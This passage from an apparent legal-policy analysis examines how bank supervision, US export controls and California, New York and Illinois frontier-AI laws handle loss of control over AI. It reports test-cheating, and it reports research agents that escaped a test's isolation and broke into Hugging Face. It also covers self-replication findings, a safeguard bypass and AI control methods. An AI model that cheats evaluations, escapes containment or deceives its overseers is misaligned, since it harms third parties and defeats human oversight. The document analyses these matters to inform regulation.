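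Financial rules, unlike most of the laws in earlier sections, draw on long experience with software that acts against its owner's wishes. In August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders and lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once. Kaminski found that AI laws made little use of such kill switches, but they are routine in financial trading. British civil rules on market manipulation also do not require proof of intent, whereas the US hacking law does.

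According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal, the Bank is studying with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank whether the authorities need circuit breakers or kill switches for a whole market. Trading is unusually easy to stop because orders pass through exchanges that can identify the firm that sent them, but nobody has an equivalent switch for an agent using stolen passwords on somebody else's servers.

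### How a bank supervisor reaches an AI company

British supervisors usually reach AI developers indirectly, through the banks that buy their technology. They expect a bank to understand what it buys, plan for a supplier's failure and make a named senior manager responsible. A bank that cannot explain how its lending model works may have to restrict the model's use, even if the developer has broken no rule. This gives developers a commercial reason to provide information, but how strong a reason depends on the bank's bargaining power. Around half of the firms in the Bank of England's 2024 survey said they only partly understood the AI they used.

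The second route is to supervise the supplier directly. Under a 2023 law, the UK Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system. Regulators can then demand information, set resilience rules, give directions and, in serious cases, limit the company's services to financial firms. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025. A year later the Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any companies, and in July 2026 the Bank of England was still stressing the importance of "operationalising" the regime.

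The EU has moved faster. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025, and that November the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designated 19 technology suppliers as critical. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell access to AI models, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The AI developers on the list were designated because banks rely on their computing services, not because of what their models might do.

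| | UK critical third party regime | EU's DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The Treasury, usually on regulators' advice | The three EU financial supervisory authorities |
| Main test | Could failure threaten financial stability or confidence? | How far do financial firms depend on the supplier, and could they replace it? |
| What supervisors can do | Demand information, make rules, give directions, limit services | Inspect, make recommendations, impose daily penalties for non-cooperation |
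| Last resort | Stop the supplier from serving financial firms | Require financial firms to suspend or end their use of the supplier |

Designating a developer would bring it into regular contact with inspectors, which the AI Office has only begun to achieve. But those inspectors would mainly check whether the service stays available. The Bank's April 2025 report describes a scenario in which a popular model fails and leaves firms unable to make urgent payments, and it cites the faulty CrowdStrike security update that disabled computers worldwide in July 2024. From this point of view, switching off a model is an accident to be prevented. If a developer discovered that a model used by hundreds of banks was misaligned, the safest action for everyone else might be to switch it off, even if that was what financial supervisors feared most.

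Central banks and supervisors sensibly make banks practise working without their suppliers. If a bank can process payments for a week without its usual AI model, shutting that model down is much less disruptive. These exercises may be financial regulation's most useful contribution to controlling AI, even though regulators had ordinary outages in mind.

### Claude Mythos and cyberattack

Cyberattack became the most urgent of the four risks in spring 2026, after Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding software flaws. By May 22, Anthropic had used the model to find 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software and had disclosed 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the newest models could carry out several stages of an attack with little human help. It tested them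 on simulated networks with no active defenders, so the results do not show that a model could break into a well-protected bank unnoticed.

British authorities responded within weeks. In May 2026 the Bank, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury issued a joint statement telling firms to make sure their boards understood the threat, repair flaws faster, keep track of suppliers' software, restrict access to their systems and prepare to recover from an attack. An industry group met with the authorities and the National Cyber Security Centre that month and published guidance in June. In July the Bank started a forum where financial firms with access to advanced models could share what they learned with regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

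The repairs can also cause harm. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, around 20 times its usual number. A bank that had to install changes at that rate in old, interconnected payment systems might cause an outage. The Committee therefore considered three outcomes. In the best case, defenders keep up and the financial system is only under constant strain. In an intermediate case, large banks protect themselves, but smaller shared suppliers, or sectors such as telecoms, spread disruption to many firms at once. In the worst case, attackers get powerful models quickly, unrepaired flaws accumulate, and an attack reaches payments and trading across the system.

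Planning for more than one outcome is a strength because it does not require an exact probability, which risk regulators often lack. The Bank can ask whether banks would survive a severe but plausible event without knowing whether it will happen in two years or twenty. Its 2027 test of operational resilience will include an attack involving frontier AI, and the authorities planned their own exercise for December 2026, with several simultaneous incidents. Proposals on cyber risk, open for consultation until February 26, 2027, would clarify existing requirements without adding any.

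Nearly all of this is meant to make banks defend themselves better, and does not require Anthropic or OpenAI to test or train a model differently. In discussing misalignment, the July report cites a May 2026 report by METR, which concluded that AI agents inside leading companies plausibly had the means to start running copies of themselves without permission, but could not do so robustly. The Committee used this as evidence that attackers' tools still had limits. An AI safety specialist would have read the same finding as a warning about the developers' own agents, which within weeks had broken into Hugging Face.

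The response also depends on other countries. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, told the G20 group of large economies in August that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). Even a well-prepared British bank can stop making payments if a foreign supplier fails.

### Debt and share prices

The fourth risk concerns AI as an investment. By June 2026, AI companies made up about half the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, compared with about a quarter in 2022. They were also borrowing heavily. Five large technology companies accounted for 3% of outstanding investment-grade corporate debt in US dollars at the end of 2025, but more than 15% of new issues in the first months of 2026. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that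 the Bank of England estimates the largest companies' AI-related bonds for the whole year at more than $305 billion.

In November, the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI developer that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. Both companies then appear to be growing, but both may suffer if outside customers buy less than expected.

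Bank staff modelled a 45% fall in US share prices over six quarters and much higher borrowing costs for companies. In this scenario, UK output fell by 2.2 percentage points, which is serious but milder than the crises that British banks had already withstood in stress tests. Government bond markets kept working, and the Bank acknowledged that the damage could have been greater if they had come under pressure.

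This analysis is useful for anyone with a pension, but it is largely separate from whether AI is safe, since a developer can go bankrupt or be very profitable whether or not its models are dangerous. An accident could still affect financial stability by frightening investors. Bailey said in November that AI investment could threaten stability if public trust weakened, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). The more pension funds and insurers lend to AI companies, the more expensive it becomes for a government to halt a dangerous project, which gives the government an incentive to let it continue.

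### The Hugging Face break-in as a financial incident

The July 2026 break-in matters in this category mainly if it hits a financial firm or one of its suppliers.

| Question | Answer under financial stability rules |
|---|---|
| Whose interest? | Everyone who relies on payments, credit and markets |
| What triggers the law? | Disruption, or a serious weakness, at a financial firm, in a market or at a designated supplier |
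| Who bears the duty? | Financial firms, and suppliers that the authorities have designated |
| Before or after harm? | Mostly before |
| What must the authority show? | That a firm or designated supplier falls short of its resilience duties |
| What can it order? | Information, tests, repairs, limits on using a supplier |

The attack by OpenAI's agents on another technology company would not by itself have given OpenAI a duty to the Bank of England. A bank that kept private data on Hugging Face would have had to find out what the agents had read, and perhaps report the incident to its supervisor. The case would have been much more serious if the agents had altered a popular model instead of copying files, because many banks might have installed the altered version. That is close to the Bank of England's scenario in which many lenders share a flawed component.

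In that situation, financial supervisors would not have had to settle the legal questions that prosecutors and the AI Office find difficult. They could have told banks to stop using the component without showing that anyone intended the attack, that OpenAI had released the research model or that a customer had lost money. A bank that keeps clean backups can restore its systems whether the intruder was a criminal gang or an AI agent trying to fool a scoring program.

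Because the supervisors disregard causes, they are also limited in what they can prevent. They could have had every bank repaired and running again by the end of July, and OpenAI could still have restarted the test with the same agents in August.

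## National security: testing institutes, procurement and export controls

Bank supervisors can tell banks to stop using an AI model, but they cannot make the developer withdraw it. US national security officials did almost that on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that no foreign national could use its two most powerful models without a licence. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. The order affected far more people than Italy's ban on ChatGPT, and the government explained it much less.

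### Securitisation

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described securitisation, the process by which an issue becomes a security issue. Someone with authority presents the issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as a state. If the audience accepts the claim, the authority can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow. For example, a health minister who wants money for vaccines normally has to argue with the finance minister, but a government that persuades the public that an epidemic threatens the nation can close the borders overnight.

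The three scholars generally saw securitisation as "a failure to deal with issues as normal politics". Emergencies cut debate short and give power to whoever defines the threat. The scholars accepted that securitisation is sometimes necessary, and their theory does not address whether a given threat is real. Loss of control over AI could threaten human survival, which is a good reason to involve powerful agencies. But those agencies mostly have experience with enemies, and there may be no enemy behind a misaligned model.

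### From AI safety to AI security

The British and American governments both founded AI safety institutes in November 2023 and removed the word "safety" from their names in 2025, after a shift in political mood. At a summit in Paris that February, US Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

The UK institute's founding document gave it four testing priorities: abilities that people could misuse, effects on society, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. Three days after Vance's speech, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The announcement said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. These examples all involved people misusing AI and did not include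 loss of control.

The institute later expanded its work on misalignment. In April 2025 it released RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers. Its research agenda of May 2025 covered autonomous systems, alignment, and methods for controlling models that may be untrustworthy. In July it launched the Alignment Project, a research fund that began with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models' success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. The institute has since studied whether models notice that they are being tested.

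The American change went further. The US AI Safety Institute had promised to study risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to look for hidden flaws in adversaries' AI, and to oppose burdensome regulation by foreign governments.

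In its best-known evaluation that year, CAISI tested DeepSeek's Chinese models and found that agents built on them were much easier for outsiders to hijack than agents built on American models. CAISI also continued some work on misalignment, and in December 2025 it described models that had cheated on coding and hacking tests, for example by finding solutions online. It treated this mainly as a measurement problem, since cheating makes a score unreliable. Seven months later, the same behaviour caused a security incident at Hugging Face.

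The new name may have helped CAISI survive under an administration that disliked the word "safety", but money probably matters more than either name. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that CAISI has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends.

### The federal response to Claude Mythos

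Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose ability to find software flaws alarmed bank supervisors in spring 2026, also changed US policy. President Trump had promised not to burden AI developers with regulation. On June 2 he signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

The order tells several agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security adds that the order could not lawfully have done so, because it invokes no statute that would support mandatory licensing.

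The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Biden order that Trump revoked on his first day back in office, had a wider scope. It required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results. Its definition of a dangerous model gave three examples: one that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to build, one that enables powerful cyberattacks, and one that can evade human control through deception. The 2026 definition keeps only the cyberattack example.

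#### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic had meanwhile released two newer models, Mythos 5 for selected organisations and Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards, for the public. According to Rasser, Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the safeguards, and the company's chief executive passed the finding to the Treasury Secretary. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic about a day later.

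The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the problem was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, summarises the government's case as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the technique could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the technique revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. Neither side has published enough for an outsider to decide who is right. Anthropic is right that no developer can yet block every such technique, but that is also a reason not to sell a sufficiently dangerous model.

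The government relaxed the order in stages, allowing approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifting the remaining controls on June 30. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) notes that it was unclear how Anthropic had resolved the original concern.

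| Date in 2026 | Action | Who acted | Legal power | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Order creating hacking tests and early access | President | Authority over federal agencies | No |
| June 12 | Licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Export control law | Yes |
| June 26 | Limited first release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | None announced | No |
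| June 30 | End of the licence requirement | Commerce Department | Export control law | Anthropic made commitments, and Commerce can reimpose the controls |
| August | Final framework for testing and early access | White House and agencies | The June 2 order | No |

#### How voluntary is the framework?

Several critics think the framework is voluntary only in name. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that after the government punished Anthropic, no developer could feel free to refuse a request. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners two weeks later and released the model broadly only after the administration agreed. Although it comes from a think tank with very different politics, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the result as involuntary preapproval.

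They are probably right about the pressure, but a licensing statute, unlike pressure, would specify which models need approval, how the government must decide and where a developer can appeal. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through such a process. Under the present arrangement, a well-connected company may get a quick answer while a smaller one waits.

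The framework also has little to do with misalignment. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported its completion in August, weeks after rogue agents had broken into companies. A hacking test can show that a model can break into a computer, but not whether it would do so without permission. The 30 days of access also come before release, so a model its developer plans to keep in-house may never enter the process.

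Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved the broad release of GPT-5.6. That day, agents built partly on GPT-5.6 Sol got around the isolation of OpenAI's hacking test, and within a week they had attacked Hugging Face. The government's review may have been entirely correct about what customers could do with the model, but these agents were running in OpenAI's own test.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

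Anthropic was already in court against another part of the government. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, by the law firm Wiley, says that in 2025 the company won its first direct contract with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The department then wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

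When negotiations failed in early 2026, the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive purchases when an adversary might sabotage or subvert a system. Section 4713 of Title 41 gives agencies a similar power and covers sabotage by "any person". Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington that these were separate designations, which is why two sets of judges have considered nearly the same facts.

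The department has a serious argument for its position. Elected officials and military commanders, not suppliers, answer for the use of force. If Claude were part of a military operation, its supplier could object at a critical moment. The law already covers surveillance and weapons, so the department could also say that it didn't need a second set of rules from a contractor.

Anthropic replied that the department could buy from another company. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued that the law required less intrusive measures first, and that the government normally keeps the supply-risk label for companies from adversary countries. One of Anthropic's exceptions, on fully autonomous weapons, also concerned safety in the ordinary sense. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that current models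 were not reliable enough for such weapons.

The courts have so far ruled differently on the two designations. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the Title 10 designation, calling it "contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious". Semafor noted that the department remained free to choose other contractors. In April, the Washington appeals court refused to pause the Title 41 designation, without deciding whether it was lawful. According to MeriTalk, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war.

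In August the California judge ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its views and denied it a fair chance to respond. The government's own conduct was strong evidence that it did not really fear sabotage. It had considered using emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, had kept negotiating after the designation, and was discussing work on Mythos. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal and that the Washington case was still pending.

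Anthropic has the better argument about the designation, even if the Pentagon should control how it uses AI. The department's legitimate interest was a dependable supplier, and it could have protected that interest by changing suppliers. Instead it used a law against sabotage in a dispute over contract terms.

Defence purchasing could also make AI safer. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires developers to test that a weapon works as commanders expect, and to reduce the chance that a failure leads to an unintended attack. The rule covers how the weapon behaves even when no enemy has tampered with it. A buyer as large as the Pentagon could demand similar evidence for AI agents that write software or run networks.

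### Export controls

Export control law governs who may obtain a technology. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Officials look mainly at a chip's performance, destination, recipient and intended use. These criteria suit chips, but applying them to an AI model would not show whether it obeys its developer.

The June order was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The Commerce Department relied on an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. It also used the "deemed export" rule, under which giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. The rule covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that this could have excluded some of the researchers the company needed to fix the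 problem.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law reaches that far. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. The department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Its best argument for treating access as an export may be distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers. But the rules do not treat giving a foreign national a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

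Rozenshtein finds the legal theory at least plausible, because some answers might contain information someone needs to build a controlled cyberweapon. That would better justify restricting those answers than banning every foreign user. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. A Biden-era rule briefly put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

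According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean that a model does what its developer intended. None of the conditions Sobhan lists requires testing whether a model does this.

China has proposed its own export controls. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) that the October 16 draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft therefore does not cover the kind of access that Washington cut off in June. It also exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports.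 ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

The commerce ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse. Licensing could keep a dangerous model from a criminal group, but a misaligned model would be just as misaligned when run by an approved buyer or on its developer's own computers in Hangzhou.

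### One Chinese word for safety and security

British and American officials could signal a change of policy by replacing "safety" with "security". This would be difficult in Chinese, because *anquan* means both. A Chinese document on AI *anquan* may concern faulty software, cyberattacks, political stability or machines that escape human control, and a translator has to choose between the two English words each time.

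China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024, covers harmful content and threats to national security. It also warns that AI might one day acquire resources, replicate itself and try to take control from humans. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the framework could include loss of control without displacing security concerns. The disadvantage is that a promise to strengthen *anquan* may mean stricter censorship, better engineering or both.

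In November 2026, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

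Under Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's definition, the essay is an attempt at securitisation, since it names a threat to survival. It does not commit the government to any particular rule, but it is important evidence that concern about loss of control is not confined to Western researchers. It may make an agreement with China easier to discuss. It could equally justify giving China's security agencies more power over AI companies.

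### Exemptions from other laws

A national security purpose can also exempt an AI system from other laws. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies to private companies as well as armies. It reflects the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states.

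Suppose a company builds an agent to find weaknesses in computer networks and supplies identical copies to a hospital and an intelligence agency. The Act can apply to the hospital's copy, but not to the agency's copy while it is used only for intelligence work. If the agency later lends its copy to the police for ordinary investigations, the Act applies to that copy too. The danger that the agent will ignore its instructions is the same in all three uses. Article 2(3) mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models, so a developer that also sells its model to civilian customers probably still has duties under Article 55.

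Other laws have similar gaps. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI lets countries exempt activities that protect their national security. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court shielded military contractors from many design-defect claims when the government had approved reasonably precise specifications and the contractor had disclosed the dangers it knew about. A family that could sue the maker of a faulty civilian AI agent might therefore have no claim against the maker of a military one.

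### The cost of secrecy

The White House finished its testing framework in August but did not publish it. It was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had been allowed to read it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Large companies could therefore prepare for rules their smaller competitors had never seen. Groups on both the left and the right have asked for the framework to be published.

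Some secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published the exact hacking tasks it uses to test models, developers could train models to pass them and attackers would learn which weaknesses worried the government most. But the agency could keep the tasks secret and still publish the procedure, the deadlines and the grounds for appeal.

Another weakness, according to *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), is that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The federation proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already do classified work and don't depend on AI developers for money.

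Secrecy could be especially harmful to research on misalignment. Outsiders understand the Hugging Face break-in fairly well because OpenAI and METR published long reports about why the agents acted as they did. If a classified test showed that a model had deceived its testers, other developers using similar training methods might never find out.

### Expertise, access and speed

Supporters of a security-led approach can reply that the alternatives are worse. Few data protection officials or state judges have ever tested a hacking agent. CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations and has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. The James Madison Institute points to a proposal under which developers would agree to let CAISI see any model with significant new abilities several weeks before public release, giving the government time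 to find threats without a new law. Arnold and Llerena, who want much stronger reporting duties than today's, also expect the federal government to lead on serious security risks and loss of control, because states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to do so.

Speed is the other advantage. The Commerce Department restricted Fable about a day after Amazon's warning. The Garante took ten days to act against ChatGPT, and the European AI Office was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers more than four months after the July break-in. If a model were copying itself across the internet, a day's delay could matter a great deal.

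Security agencies' concept of the insider threat also fits misalignment better than their statutes do. An employee with a clearance may be disloyal, so agencies limit what each person can reach, record what people do and require two people for the most dangerous actions. None of these precautions depends on knowing the employee's motives. Researchers in AI control, including some at the UK institute, apply the same approach to models. They assume that a model may be working against its developer and design the surrounding system so that the model can do little damage.

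This expertise is a strong reason to involve security agencies, but involving them does not require secret rules or improvised powers. Rasser proposes a statutory agency, built on CAISI, that would review models during the 30 days before release. In an emergency, it could examine a specific danger within 72 hours and impose temporary limits, which it would then have 30 days to justify in writing. A minor flaw might require only a repair and closer monitoring. Critics object that CAISI is too political because the commerce secretary can dismiss its leaders at will. Rasser agrees, and would give the agency's leaders fixed terms and protect its budget by law. His plan still depends heavily on release, so Congress would have to extend it to internal deployment if it wanted the agency to review models like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

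### The Hugging Face break-in without an enemy

Until OpenAI came forward, it was reasonable to suspect a foreign intelligence service of the attack on Hugging Face, and American security agencies would have had good reason to investigate. After that, the case involved no spy to expel, foreign buyer to refuse or saboteur in a supply chain.

| Question | Answer under national security law |
|---|---|
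| Whose interest? | The state, its armed forces and essential services |
| What triggers the law? | A hostile actor, a dangerous capability, a risky supplier or a transfer to foreigners |
| Who bears the duty? | Exporters and government suppliers; other developers mostly by agreement |
| Before or after harm? | Mostly before |
| What must the authority show? | That a transfer or supplier threatens national security, often without publishing the evidence |
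| What can it order? | Licences, limits on access, exclusion from government contracts |

The NSA's classified test might well have identified OpenAI's research model as exceptionally capable at hacking. The June order would then have let OpenAI offer the government access before releasing the model, but OpenAI never planned to release it. The Commerce Department could have required a licence before foreign nationals used the model. That requirement would have kept some of OpenAI's staff from using it but would not have stopped the agents.

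Export law would have been more useful if the agents had copied the research model to a server abroad. Sending controlled technology out of the country is an export, and a US appeals court held in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993) that the government can impose civil penalties for export violations without proving intent, which is the main obstacle to a case under the federal hacking law. But since the 2025 repeal, no general rule puts model weights on the control list, so the department would probably have had to know that the model existed and send OpenAI a letter about that particular model before the copy left the country.

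## Laws written for catastrophic AI risk: California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law about disasters that AI models could cause, including ones that no enemy directs. California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but it may not have required OpenAI to report the attack, although its opening findings mention both AI-enabled hacking and loss of control.

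### Three similar laws, one of them in force

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. In September 2025 he signed Wiener's SB 53, a less strict version that took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that became law in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, says the amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, days before the attack on Hugging Face. Most of it also applies from January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. As of early December 2026, California's law is the only one of the three in force.

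California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* share most of their wording. All three define a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Later training counts toward the total. If a company uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ to teach it to use tools, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the laws apply.

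Most duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but only large ones face penalties for not reporting.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief |
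| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In all three states, a developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

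These laws avoid the main difficulty with the EU AI Act because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a large enough model, even if it has no customers and never releases the model. If the training of OpenAI's research model passed the threshold, SB 53 covered that model from the start, even though OpenAI never intended to sell it.

### What developers must publish

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, such as how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft. The developer must follow this framework. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance or about catastrophic risk, although it has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

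A large developer therefore cannot avoid a deception claim by staying silent about safety, as it might under consumer protection law. California also wouldn't have to show that a false statement mattered to anyone buying a product. California's November complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If any of those policies were in its published framework, OpenAI may also have violated SB 53.

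The weakness is that developers write the frameworks themselves. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, which allows vague commitments that are easier to keep than precise ones. New York requires the company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. From 2028, Illinois will require a yearly audit by a firm that has no financial interest in the developer and has access to unredacted documents. The auditor could discover that a company had ignored its own rules for isolating tests, but would not have to judge whether those rules were good enough.

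The duty to publish a transparency report still depends on release. It applies when a developer makes a new frontier model available to others, and large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments. The duty does not apply if the developer shares the model mainly so that someone can evaluate it, so OpenAI did not have to publish a report for its research model.

### Internal use

The frameworks must explain how a company manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of this risk, normally every three months. These are probably the most valuable provisions in the three laws for addressing loss of control, since few other laws require a company to tell anyone about a model that only its own staff use.

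The duty to send a summary applies only to assessments that the company has carried out. Arnold and Llerena warn that when a law requires companies to report risk assessments but sets no minimum standard for them, a company has a reason to assess less carefully or not at all. California also lets developers choose another reasonable schedule for sending summaries, whereas in New York and Illinois they need officials' agreement.

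An earlier version of SB 53 would have made developers' risk assessments for internal models public. An analysis from the California Legislature lists the removal of this provision among the late changes to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. New York made a similar cut to its penalties. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original RAISE Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones.

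SB 53 gives the state few ways to check whether a company is complying. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California and Illinois protect whistleblowers, but only employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A covered employee who disagreed with OpenAI's decision to let the test continue after the June 27 alert could have gone to California's attorney general. The law would have protected that employee only if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking SB 53, or that a catastrophic risk posed a specific and substantial danger to the public. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

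### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three laws define a critical safety incident identically, as any one of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

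A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

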